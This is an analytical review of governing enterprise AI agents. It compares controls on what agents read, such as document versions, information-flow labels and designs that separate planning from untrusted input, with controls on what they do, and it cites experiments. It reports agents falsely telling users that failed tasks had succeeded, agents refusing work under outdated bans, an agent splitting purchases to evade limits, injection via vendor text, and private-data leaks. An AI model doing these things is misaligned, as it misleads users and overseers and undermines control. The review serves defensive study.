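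A wrong score needs a different remedy. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) sets out tests for high-risk actions, including tests for evidence that comes from the wrong provider or expires between the decision and its execution. It also requires policy versions to match exactly before a system can reuse a permission. The paper notes that these tests don't establish whether the provider's statement is true. If the risk service signs a score of 42, the signature shows who supplied the score but not whether it describes the vendor correctly.

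Both designs also miss other errors because they mostly judge one item at a time. An agent with a $100,000 ceiling could split a $120,000 purchase into three contracts of $40,000, and each would pass unless the constitution had a rule about totals. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar weakness by dividing protected information among several agents. A check that read each piece alone let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while one that read all the pieces together let through none and blocked no additional permitted actions. The researchers built these cases to isolate the effect, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

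Some rules are also hard to test numerically. If the policy requires a vendor to have "adequate" security, AgentBound can require a person's approval, but someone still has to judge what is adequate.

### CAGE-1 and the order of the work

*CAGE-1* treats the two kinds of governance as successive layers, with evaluation on top. Roopam Sure wrote it after a report on governed knowledge and another on a control plane, which is a shared layer that coordinates identity, policy, memory and execution across a company's AI systems. *CAGE-1* sets out how to decide whether an agent built on those layers is ready for use.

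The framework scores an agent on 12 dimensions, from 0 for uncontrolled to 4 for controls that the company enforces, monitors and can replay. The dimensions include trust in retrieved documents, policy enforcement and tool safety. An agent should reach at least level 3 on every high-risk dimension before it goes into use. The procurement agent might score well on authority and tool safety but fail on retrieval, and its high scores wouldn't make up for that failure.

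Evaluators also introduce faults on purpose, including outdated documents, missing approvals and contradictory sources. In one scenario, an agent that handles leave requests finds an outdated policy and remembers an exception the company once made for another employee. It should ignore both, follow the current rule for the requesting employee's location and refer any request for an exception to a person.

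AgentBound uses replay to confirm a past verdict under the rules of the time. *CAGE-1* also reruns a decision after changing the authority, evidence or policy. In its payment scenario, the agent holds a $75,000 payment because company policy requires extra approval above $50,000, and releases it once the approval arrives. An evaluator could test the vendor decision the same way by replacing the 70-point policy with the 50-point one. If the vendor's approval still went through, the agent would not be applying the limit.

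The framework has no empirical results. Sure describes the scenarios as illustrative, although the table for the payment case has a column headed "Observed difference" and shows tool safety rising from level 1 to level 4. Those scores show how an evaluator might fill in the form. Sure proposes trying the method on three to five agents before wider use, and acknowledges that the framework can expose ambiguous policies and incomplete evidence but can't correct them.

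## Where each control depends on the other, and where one can replace the other

Preventing the wrong vendor approval required a rule that tied the approval to the version of the policy the agent had read. Security researchers developed such rules decades before language models. These rules are the strongest argument against governing what agents do separately from what they read, because if an agent's permissions depend on what it has read, nobody can decide what it may do without knowing the state of its documents.

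### Integrity levels and audits

Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which expresses how far people can rely on it. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, sums up his principle: data of low integrity should not influence actions that need better inputs. Under one version of the model, the low-water-mark rule, a program's own level falls with what it reads. Write *i*(*p*) for the program's level and *i*(*x*) for the level of a piece of data:

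- After the program reads *x*, *i*(*p*) becomes the smaller of *i*(*p*) and *i*(*x*).
- The program may write to *x* only if *i*(*x*) is no higher than *i*(*p*).

Suppose a company assigns level 3 to its approved policies and its contract register, level 2 to staff notes, and level 1 to anything from outside. The procurement agent starts at level 3.

| What the agent reads | Its level afterwards | May it enter a contract? |
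|---|---|---|
| The current risk policy (3) | 3 | Yes |
| A colleague's notes on the vendor (2) | 2 | No |
| The vendor's brochure (1) | 1 | No |

Under this rule, an agent that reads a vendor's brochure loses its permission to approve, even though nobody has edited its permissions. The rule would prevent the brochure from manipulating the agent into an approval. It would also block every legitimate approval in which the agent had opened the brochure, and a procurement agent can hardly avoid reading what vendors send.

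The archived risk policy is a harder case because Biba's rule restricts an agent's actions according to the levels of the documents it reads, and someone has to judge what those levels should be. If someone lowers the policy's level on the day the company replaces it, the agent that reads it can no longer approve the vendor. If nobody does, the old policy stays at level 3 and the contract goes through.

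Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, started from accounting, where the main worries are fraud and error. They require staff to change important records only through certified procedures, such as double-entry bookkeeping. They also require checks that the records are valid, such as an audit that reconciles the books with the outside world. A warehouse needs both controls, because perfect bookkeeping will carry a wrong opening count forward indefinitely, and an accurate count will soon become wrong if nobody controls the entries.

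Their model also eases the brochure problem. A certified procedure may take in unchecked data and either turn it into a valid record or reject it. In the vendor example, a clerk could confirm the company's registration number before it enters the file. Outside information can then reach an important decision, but only through a step designed for that purpose.

### When the verdict depends on earlier steps

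Kaptein and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents. They define each policy *j* as a function

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *Pᵢ*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The inputs, in order, are the agent's identity, its steps so far (*Pᵢ*), the proposed action and a record that all the company's agents share. Every step in *Pᵢ* includes its output, so whatever the agent has read can affect the verdict. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores *Pᵢ* and uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

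One of their example policies covers messages that leave the company. Each source of data has a sensitivity rating, and the score for an outside message is the highest rating among the sources the agent has accessed, divided by the top of the scale. On a scale of 10, an agent that has read only a price list rated 1 gets a score of 0.1 for emailing a supplier. If it has also opened a salary file rated 8, the same email scores 0.8, and the software may block it or hold it for a person to review.

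The formula depends on the rating someone gave the salary file. If that person entered 1 by mistake, the score stays at 0.1 and the email goes out, even though the action check works as designed.

To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate

*vᵢ* = 1 − ∏*ⱼ*(1 − π*ⱼ*)

The paper describes the combined score as the probability that the action breaks at least one policy, which is correct only if the risks are independent. If two policies each give a score of 0.5 because of the salary file, the combined score is 0.75, although there is only one risk. The paper acknowledges that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. It reports no experiments. Two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, which is developing an engine of this type. That engine treats the scores as severity ratings because nobody has yet tested them as probabilities.

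### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control makes the link between reading and acting more systematic. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a design that attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label can list the people who may see the data. As the agent reads, software combines the labels of everything in the agent's context, and before each tool call it checks the combined labels against the tool's policy.

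Suppose an agent reads a draft contract that Ana and Ben may see, then a salary note that Ben and Carol may see. Only Ben may see both, so the agent may send its summary only to Ben. If it then opens the vendor's brochure, its context also becomes untrusted, and it can no longer use tools that require trusted input. The loss of trust follows the low-water-mark rule with two levels, and the limit on who may receive the summary follows a matching rule for secrets.

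An agent that reads widely would soon be unable to do anything important. FIDES and CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, therefore divide the work between two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the basic pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which a second model with no tools reads instead. For example, the planner might decide to copy the delivery date from the brochure into the purchase file. The second model extracts the date, and software passes it on without showing the planner the brochure.

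*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, explains that CaMeL separates control flow (which steps happen) from data flow (the values that pass through them). The brochure can supply a date but can't add a step. The date may still be false, so it keeps its untrusted label, and a policy can block its use in decisions that need more reliable data.

*Language-Based Agent Control* proposes a looser arrangement, in which a helper agent that reads outside text may have tools, but what it has read limits how it can use them. Once the helper has read a page from an outside site, it is labeled with that site, and it gets an error if it tries to write to anything that only the user may influence. A helper that has read nothing suspicious keeps its tools.

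*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on both FIDES and CaMeL, assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. These designs therefore do not address the case where a planner misreads the current risk policy.

### The price in unfinished tasks

Labels tend to accumulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that more useful work is lost as tasks need more tool calls.

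A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each reading step has a one-in-ten chance of returning something that lowers the agent's label, and a single lowering is enough to block the final action. After three such steps, the agent can still act in 73% of runs. After ten, it can act in only 35%. (Real steps aren't independent, and splitting the work between two models avoids some of the loss.)

Some tasks go unfinished for reasons other than the labels, however. *Language-Based Agent Control* found that its agent failed some tasks even with no policies switched on, mostly because the model refused to do them. A fair estimate of how much the policies reduce task completion requires comparing the same agent with and without them.

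Better control of documents, including good records of their provenance, can let a company run the same action checks and lose fewer tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documentation, and that strict rules can stop them from finishing such work. It suggests that a signature from an authenticated maintainer might justify looser restrictions. In procurement, if the company has confirmed where a certificate came from, the certificate could keep its "trusted" label and the agent could finish the approval. This is a reason to budget for document controls and action checks together, even if different teams run them.

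### Text that is both knowledge and rule

The document an agent reads and the rule about its actions are often the same text. A returns policy informs an agent that customers have 30 days to return an item, and it also forbids a refund on day 45.

Skill files are a clearer example. A skill is a package of instructions for one task, which an agent loads when it needs them. *Knowledge Activation* gives a sample skill for releasing software. The skill lists the steps, limits releases to weekdays between 09:00 and 16:00 UTC, and requires a person's approval for the most critical services, known as Tier 1. If the company extends the approval requirement to Tier 2 but one engineer's computer still holds last month's copy of the skill, the agent on that computer will release a Tier 2 service without asking anyone.

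An auditor could correctly call this either a failure of knowledge, because the agent read an outdated document, or a failure of behaviour, because it skipped a required approval. The agent followed the procedure in its copy, but the rule in force had changed. Auditors can distinguish sound procedure from a correct result only if they agree on which version of the procedure applies, and here that is in dispute.

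Something like this can happen at Yahoo, which introduced a collection of 87 such skills. The person who led that work wrote *Knowledge Activation*. Engineers install the collection once and often don't update it until they notice an announcement. When the paper appeared, no automatic check compared their copy with the latest one, and the company couldn't tell how many people were using old versions.

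In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) looked for signs of the same problem in 452 of the most popular public repositories on GitHub. Of these, 220 had at least one file written to brief coding agents. In the median file that named locations in its repository, 22% of those locations didn't exist, or 9.5% under a stricter definition of a location. Some of the missing locations aren't mistakes, because they refer to files that the software creates later. Files that had missed more repository changes since their last update didn't have more missing locations, so the survey doesn't show that files become steadily less accurate when nobody updates them.

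Gholinejad's remedy is to keep a project's basic rules, decisions and skills in one versioned store, where each fact has a single owner and other texts refer to it without copying it. This removes the stale copy on the engineer's computer, provided the computer consults the store. But a single store also removes the cross-check that a second copy can offer, as with the mistyped vendor limit of 80. A single copy still seems better for most rules, because people forget to update duplicates far more often than they use them to catch typing errors.

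### Withholding documents and removing permissions

The case for replacing action control with knowledge control is strongest for secrecy. An agent that has never received a salary file can't disclose it, however badly it reasons. A check on outgoing messages has to recognise the salaries however the agent words them. If the task doesn't need the file, withholding it is simpler and more reliable than monitoring what the agent does with it.

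Some tasks require sensitive data. A payroll agent has to read salaries, so the company must control where it sends them. Agents can also get information from each other. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that keeps its advisory work separate from its trading. An advisory agent that has read about a pending deal asks a trading agent for help, and the reply contains related information from the trading side. Both agents have kept to their own permissions, but the advisory agent now holds a combination of information that the bank meant to prevent. Withholding a file from an agent therefore works only if the company also controls what other agents tell it, which is a control on actions.

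Withholding information can replace control over an agent's actions when the only goal is secrecy, but it can also make the agent's decisions worse. If a shop hides its fraud records from its refund agent to protect customers' privacy, the agent can't leak those records, but it may pay someone whom they would have exposed.

Removing an agent's ability to write to company systems appears to replace controls on what it reads. If the procurement agent can only make recommendations, reading an archived policy can't lead it to sign a $40,000 contract. The limit holds even for mistakes nobody foresaw, which document checks can't be guaranteed to prevent.

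The recommendation is still wrong, though, and somebody will act on it. An employee sees a summary that compares a score of 62 with a limit of 70. The summary is internally consistent, so unless the employee looks up the current limit, they will sign the same contract. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has a mass of context to read and little time may only be a rubber stamp. Some advice does harm without any later approval. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that the return period is over, the customer may keep the coat instead of returning it.

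Removing an agent's write access replaces document control only where the harm comes from the agent's own changes to a system. It does not improve the agent's advice, and it makes the quality of that advice depend on whether the person receiving it reads from a better source.

### Putting the rules inside the knowledge

The best argument in *Knowledge Activation* for putting rules into the skills that agents read is that agents can then plan around the rules. Suppose someone asks an agent to release software at 17:00 UTC. If the rule is only in an outside check, the agent may prepare the whole release before the check blocks it. If the skill states the permitted hours, the agent can schedule the release for the next morning. The rules are also distributed with the skill, and when an agent combines several skills, all their limits apply.

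The paper offers some evidence from a survey at Yahoo, in which 66% of the active users who answered the question agreed that the skills helped them follow company policy on the first try. The system's developers designed the survey, which measured only engineers' opinions. There was no comparison group, and half of the 40 active users had received a better model during the same period.

The strongest reply comes from the paper's own design. The paper rejects relying on an external policy engine alone, but it doesn't propose doing without one. The software that runs the agent still refuses any tool call outside the limits a skill declares. Many of the checks are scripts that return a pass or a fail, so a model's arguments can't change the result, though at Yahoo the scripts covered only some of the skills. The proposal mainly changes where the company writes its rules.

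A rule inside a skill also depends on the agent loading that skill. Yahoo's assistant sometimes used the company's search engine first, even when a suitable skill existed. In another case it loaded a different team's skill for building software and gave the wrong guidance. An agent that finds the release command on an old internal web page may never learn about the permitted hours. A check in the release tool would apply regardless of what the agent had read.

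A company has good reason to put the rule both in the text the agent reads and in a check on what the agent does. The text lets the agent make a sensible plan, and the check catches the runs in which it doesn't. Ideally, software would generate both from one approved statement of the rule. Otherwise, the agent may plan by one version while the check enforces another.

### Governing the record and the check together

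Gholinejad goes further and argues that governance has to act on the knowledge behind a change and on the check that guards it. He is writing about coding agents that produce more than people can review. Let *r* be the number of changes per week, *k* the number of records each change relies on, and *s* the chance that a record is stale. People can review *c* changes per week, and a reviewer notices a change based on a stale record with probability *d*. The number that escape is

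*E* = *r*[1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*](1 − ρ*d*), where ρ = min(1, *c*/*r*)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the records is stale, and ρ is the share of changes that people review. The table uses Gholinejad's illustrative values (*k* = 5, *d* = 0.8, and *s* = 0.05 or 0.01) and assumes 300 changes a week, of which people can review 100.

| Arrangement | Changes based on a stale record | Changes that escape |
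|---|---|---|
| Human review only | 68 | 50 |
| Human review with fresher records | 15 | 11 |
| An automatic check on every change, which catches 90% | 68 | 7 |
| The automatic check with fresher records | 15 | 1.5 |

On these numbers the automatic check does more than the fresher records, but a company that buys the check can't leave its records alone. As the kettle refund showed, a check can't detect a stale record unless something has marked it as stale. The 90% in the table assumes that someone already tracks which records have lost their source. If the marks cover only half of the affected changes, the check catches 45% of them and 37 escape.

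Fresher records can't replace the check either, because an agent can still contradict a current decision. The formula leaves that error out.

Gholinejad argues that even a highly capable agent, to keep the records up to date itself, would need to know which source each statement came from and whether that source has changed. Without this information, it may rewrite a document to match code that departed from the decision.

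There are good reasons to be cautious about Gholinejad's solution, a free add-on for coding agents called OSTEON. He works at OSTEON Labs and reports no measured effect. In the first release, the agent itself does the review against the project's records, so part of the check is still guidance that a model may fail to follow. That review considers a record's age, while a separate script checks for changes in its source, and the two are not yet connected. The formula also treats *s* as fixed, although an agent's own changes can make other records stale.

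Gholinejad's argument is weakest for an organisation that limits its agents to what people can review. At 100 changes a week, with the same stale records and no automatic check, about 4.5 escape. He accepts that a project may choose this limit and give up the extra output. Its reviewers would still need the current records, because a person who relies on last year's policy will approve the mistakes an agent makes by following it.

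## Experiments that change what the agent reads

A researcher can test whether a document caused a wrong result by changing the document and keeping the model, the task and the tools the same. Sulpovar and colleagues ran such a test on ContextNest, their system for approving and versioning documents. The test is small and the first author has a stake in the outcome, but the design is clear enough that readers can check the conclusions against the numbers.

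### Thirty questions with an old answer and a new one

The researchers took a small store of invented engineering documents and wrote an archived version of six of them. Each archived version contradicted the current one on five facts, such as a numerical threshold or the name of a tool. The researchers wrote 30 questions, each about one of these facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered from the documents it received, and Claude Opus 4.7 marked the answers against the current facts.

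| How the model got its documents | Average input, in tokens (pieces of words) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ContextNest tags, current versions only | 215 | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Keyword search, archived versions included | 655 | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Keyword search, current versions only | 725 | 27 of 30 (90%) |

The search score fell by one question out of 30 when archived versions were removed from the store. It should have risen if those versions were the main cause of wrong answers. But a difference of one or two questions could easily be chance, so the test doesn't measure how much harm stale documents do.

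It does show that the harm occurs. One question was which error format the company's software interfaces use. The current document specifies a published internet standard, and the archived one specifies the company's own format. The search returned the archived document, and the model confidently gave the old answer. The search's other failure, which was unrelated to versions, came on a question about what counts as a most serious incident. It missed the incident guide altogether, and the model correctly replied that its documents lacked the answer. Of the 30 questions written to provoke a stale answer, one did. The paper doesn't report how often the search returned an archived version, so it's unclear whether the model usually avoided stale answers when it received old documents or rarely received them.

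ContextNest also had an advantage over the searches because its queries used tags matched to each question. For the incident question, the tags "runbook" and "incident" led directly to the right guide. An employee's request arrives without tags, so somebody has to choose them. In an earlier run of ten questions on a store without stale versions, queries with tags got eight right and keyword search got nine, though the tagged queries again used about a third as much text.

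Sulpovar and colleagues warn against reading much into the percentages, because they wrote every question to hit a contradiction and nobody compared the judge's marks with a person's. The model also had no tools and only answered questions, so the test didn't cover the step where a wrong threshold leads to a signed contract.

### Repeating the same search

An auditor who wants to know why an agent approved a vendor might rerun the agent's search. Sulpovar and colleagues tested whether this works. They used ten templates to generate documents for each of 106 imaginary services, 1,060 in all, and ran 50 queries 20 times each without changing the documents.

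To compare two result lists *A* and *B*, they divided the number of documents the lists share by the number that appear in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Identical lists score 1. Each search returned three documents, so lists that share two documents score 0.5, and lists that share one score 0.2.

ContextNest's tags and keyword search both scored 1 on every query. Vector search, which compares numerical representations of meaning, returned different sets of documents between runs on 40 of the 50 queries. Its average score was 0.61, and its lowest was 0.21. Sulpovar and colleagues take the 0.21 to mean that nearly four in five documents changed between runs. That estimate is too high, because two lists of three documents score 0.2 when they have one document in common, which means only two in three changed.

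The settings explain much of this. Comparing a query with every document in a large store is slow, so vector search often follows links between similar documents and stops early. The researchers made it stop very early. They also rebuilt the index after every five repetitions, adding the documents in a different order each time, which changed the links. With 106 near-copies of every template, many documents must have been almost tied for a place in the top three. A pilot with 22 documents had found variation on only 17% of queries. The researchers consider the settings realistic but tested no others, so the 80% figure describes this configuration, not vector search in general.

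Still, a company that rebuilds its index every week can't assume that today's search will return what the agent read in March. It needs a log of the documents the agent actually received. With that log, the auditor doesn't need the search to be repeatable. (And a repeatable search can be repeatably wrong. One that returns the archived risk policy 20 times out of 20 would score 1.)

### An old statement beside the current one

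Two later studies come closer to measuring what the stale-version test missed. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave a model four statements, one of which answered the question correctly. They then replaced one of the unrelated statements with an obsolete version of the answer, keeping the correct statement and the same amount of text. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly before the swap. Afterward, Qwen2.5 answered 44.6% correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 87.8% correctly. In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the obsolete answer.

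The difference between the two models' results is a reason not to quote either figure as the effect of a stale document. But the comparison isolates the cause far better than a comparison of search methods, because only one statement changed.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a player belongs to, to compare a memory that discards some of its records with one that keeps everything. Both memories returned the same statement first for every test question. Yet when the statements carried no dates, the accuracy of the models reading the results differed between the two memories by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for another. A company that checks only the top result of its document search could therefore miss the problem, because the model also reads the lower results.

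False text planted in search results does similar damage. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found that a single false article among thousands of truthful ones cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model hardly searched any more (an average of 6.6 tool calls, up from 6.5) and remained confident in its answers. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%, although that sample was small. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may do better. False text does harm mainly when it is relevant to the question. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages, true or false, nearly always changed it by 6 points or less.

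Supplying the right fact doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it, either. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 episodes in which an agent's retrieved memory contained the correct, latest value. The agent acted on it in 30. The result is pilot-scale, but better documents can't fix this kind of failure, and some of it will be present in any experiment that changes only the documents.

### Agents that repeat what used to work

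Most of these tests end with the model giving an answer, but in *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that take actions. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the field for participants is called "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. They tested six models over a total of 12,624 runs.

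Two groups of agents completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received a second task of the same kind. Between the tasks, the service they used stayed the same for one group and changed without notice for the other. A third group did only the second task. The first two groups had the same tools, permissions and instructions for the second task, and differed only in whether their earlier experience came from the current version of the service.

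Some changes altered what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. The researchers tested these both with documentation that explained the meaning and with documentation that gave only the permitted range, as real documentation often does.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the range of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |
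| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

With incomplete documentation, a valid record of past work let agents succeed every time, while an outdated record left them much worse off than no record. The result in the second row is more surprising, because agents could have found the correct information with one search. In some runs, the tool's definition listed "guests" and the agent still wrote "attendees". Agents with a record, valid or outdated, searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs.

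The calendar accepted the outdated request, ignored the field it didn't recognise and stored a meeting without participants. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the meeting. With complete documentation, agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. These runs resemble the wrong vendor approval because the agent had permission to use the tool, the service accepted the call, and no rule required the agent to check the documentation again.

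When the documentation was complete, an agent with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time, and telling it that the service had changed raised this only to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation lowered success to 29% when the researchers put it among the agent's standing instructions, but raised it to 99% when they attached it to the request itself. When the documentation lacked the answer, even the attached instruction did not help.

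Telling the agent to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch worked in both settings. Success rose to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation, but the agent needed more than twice the usual number of model calls. This rule governs the agent's behaviour, but it corrects an error in what the agent knows. It works because the agent can see in the calendar that the meeting has no participants. A purchasing system has no comparable field that shows whether a contract complies with the current risk policy.

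Xu and colleagues preregistered their predictions and analysis for most of the conditions with complete documentation, but for none of those with incomplete documentation. Their services are small and artificial. Changes to real services often come several at a time, and some produce error messages.

Xu and colleagues also found a problem with tests in which researchers write the agent's history for it, as many do. When they wrote an outdated history that included a step where the agent checked its result, agents succeeded 88% of the time, against 46% when the agent had done the earlier task itself. The agents had copied the check along with everything else. Experiments that use hand-written histories may therefore understate the harm, depending on what habits the histories contain.

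### A ban that no longer applies

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closest to testing the argument about two runs with the same history. An agent inherits six one-line notes from earlier work. One of them records that a targeted discount lost customers and that nobody should use it again. The ban still applies in half of the runs, while a later record has withdrawn it in the other half. The note has the same wording in both cases, so what the agent has read so far doesn't show whether the ban still applies. The agent can look up the records behind two of the six notes before it decides how to respond to a competitor's price cut.

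In the main experiment, with the ban withdrawn, agents followed the outdated note in 116 of 150 runs, mostly using their two lookups elsewhere. In the 32 runs where an agent opened the right record, it always acted on the correction. Nakayashiki then used one of the two lookups to supply that record, and decisions that agreed with it rose from 34 to 145 of 150. When the record confirmed the ban, supplying it changed almost nothing. All ten models in a second set also showed a gain.

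The agents were too cautious and followed an outdated prohibition, declining to do something that had become acceptable. Behavioural controls are built to stop actions, so a check for forbidden steps would have found nothing to block. The procurement agent could make the same mistake by rejecting a good vendor under a limit that the company has since relaxed.

Adding the date of the latest record to every note made no measurable difference. Telling agents to look first at notes that state a limit on one of their options raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150 in a variant with three such notes. In that variant, the outdated limit was also the one that mattered most to the decision. If a different limit mattered most, the same instruction might lead an agent to check one that still applies and miss the outdated one. With four lookups instead of two, agents found the right record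 in 89% of runs without any help.

Nakayashiki worked alone and wrote the notes and records himself. The agents chose from a list of five actions but did not carry any of them out. The experiment shows what happens once a ban is out of date, but does not estimate how often bans become outdated at a real company.

### When a stale line costs only time

A stale document doesn't always lead to a wrong result. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) used three outdated instructions from real software projects, all from files that coding agents read when they start work. One gave a command for running tests, one the location of some code, and one the steps for adding a component. Each had been right until somebody moved the files it referred to. Two models fixed 22 bugs with the instruction left stale, corrected or removed, in 732 runs.

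| Stale instruction | Runs that used the old path | Bugs fixed, stale | Bugs fixed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

The agents followed the stale line only when the task led them to it, and they fixed the bugs either way. The researchers detected extra effort only with the test command, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run, and they treat this result as exploratory.

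The apparent contradiction with the calendar experiment comes from a difference in what happens after the mistake. An agent that tries to open a folder that no longer exists finds nothing and can search for the new one, but an agent that writes to an outdated field gets a success response. A stale document does the most harm when nothing later in the task contradicts it. An archived risk policy is dangerous by this standard because the purchasing system will accept the contract and the vendor will deliver the goods.

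Even the coding agents came close to trouble. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the stale test command, its first check of its own fix ran no tests at all, and the tool reported the command as successful. The agents recovered, but in 732 runs none of them corrected the instruction file, and only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path mentioned the mismatch in the final message. The next agent to read the file would start with the same bad line. (The task was to fix a bug, so this wasn't disobedience. It does mean that a company can't count on its agents to report stale documents in passing.)

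Deleting the line worked less well than correcting it. Without the instructions for adding a component, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, because the layout of the code suggested it.

### Withholding information

Other experiments take information away, and the largest removal is from the data used to train the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after filtering out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the removed subject and about as well on others. They remained worse on that subject through extensive further training meant to teach it to them.

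The researchers then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the relevant summary. Given the summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well, so the filtered models could use facts they lacked when those facts were supplied. Adding a training method that disrupts a model's handling of the topic made it harder for the models to use the supplied text, but no defence in the study held up when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

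The models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and answered test questions rather than acting as agents, so the result may not carry over in detail. Still, controlling a model's training doesn't by itself control what the model can do with a document it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could use this by leaving sensitive knowledge out of training and storing it in a database that only trusted users' sessions can reach. The safeguard would then depend on the database's permissions.

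Personal data raises the same issue on a smaller scale. In *AgentDAM* (2025), web agents leaked personal information that their task didn't require in 12% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers tried having another model remove unneeded data before the agent began and, separately, checking the agent's final output. Neither worked well enough, so they told the agent in its instructions what to treat as sensitive.

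*GapLeak* (2026) tested limits of this kind across six models and three agent frameworks. Instructions to use only the data a task needs only partly reduced improper disclosure, and agents completed fewer tasks. Disclosure occurred mainly because agents had not been given information they needed and looked for it in places they had no authority to use. A check when the agent submitted information removed most of the improper disclosure without further reducing the number of tasks completed.

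The earlier *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) was more optimistic. It found that users could leave out a good deal of personal detail without making the response worse, particularly with more capable models. But it covered only single prompts, where a chatbot that lacks a detail has to answer without it. An agent with a browser can try to find the missing detail, so withholding data changes how it behaves, and the company needs some control over where it looks next. The limits in *GapLeak* were only guidance. Blocking the other sources in software might reduce leaks, but it would not help the agent finish its tasks.

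### What stays fixed

All the comparisons of current and stale records above share a design. Write *S*(*k*, *a*) for the share of correct results when the agent's knowledge is in state *k* and its action rules are *a*. The experiments measure

*S*(current, *a*) − *S*(stale, *a*)

with *a* the same on both sides. If the difference is large, the stale record caused the failures, because nothing else changed. That is strong evidence that a failure of knowledge can occur without any change in permissions or checks, and it is evidence a log of real sessions can't supply.

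The difference may depend on which rules *a* the researchers chose, and in most of these experiments the agents worked under very few. Xu and colleagues' instruction to read back the result suggests how much the rules can matter. Without it, outdated experience lowered the success rate by about 54 percentage points with complete documentation and 77 with incomplete documentation. With it, the drop would be about 9 and 31 points, assuming that agents with valid experience still succeed every time. In this setting, where the agent could see its mistake, one added rule about behaviour removed most of the harm from outdated experience, but it removed a smaller share when the documentation was incomplete.

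## Experiments that supply the right documents or change the action controls

The experiments on stale records changed what an agent read and kept its action rules the same. The reverse experiment gives every agent the current documents and changes the controls on its actions. If current documents were enough, changing the controls would make little difference.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that experiment. All four authors work at Skilder, the company whose system they tested. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on simulated customer-service tasks with made-up data and a simulated version of Skilder's permission checks.

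### A refund policy that every agent had read

In the most useful test, a service outage has hit a business customer. Company policy requires the agent to confirm what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent offers a 50% service credit. The agent may pay a refund of up to $500 only if the customer also declines the credit. No model could guess this sequence from general knowledge, so the agent has to look it up.

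The researchers compared three interfaces through which an agent can reach its tools. With a single list, the agent sees every tool from the start. With specialists, a coordinating agent passes each job to an agent that has the tools for it. With SKILDER, the agent starts with a list of roles and receives a role's tools when it loads that role. Each of the six models made five attempts with each interface, for a total of 30 runs per interface.

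Three scenarios separate delivery (whether the policy reaches the agent), adherence (whether the agent follows it when the customer demands money) and enforcement (whether software outside the model stops a premature refund).

| Runs out of 30 | Single list | Specialists | SKILDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: agent retrieved the policy | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Delivery: full success | 22 | 12 | 19 |
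| Adherence: agent retrieved the policy | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Adherence: full success | 20 | 9 | 19 |
| No outside guard: refund paid too early | 9 | 18 | 5 |
| No outside guard: full success | 20 | 9 | 25 |
| Outside guard: refund paid too early | 0 | not tested | 0 |
| Outside guard: full success | 27 | not tested | 24 |

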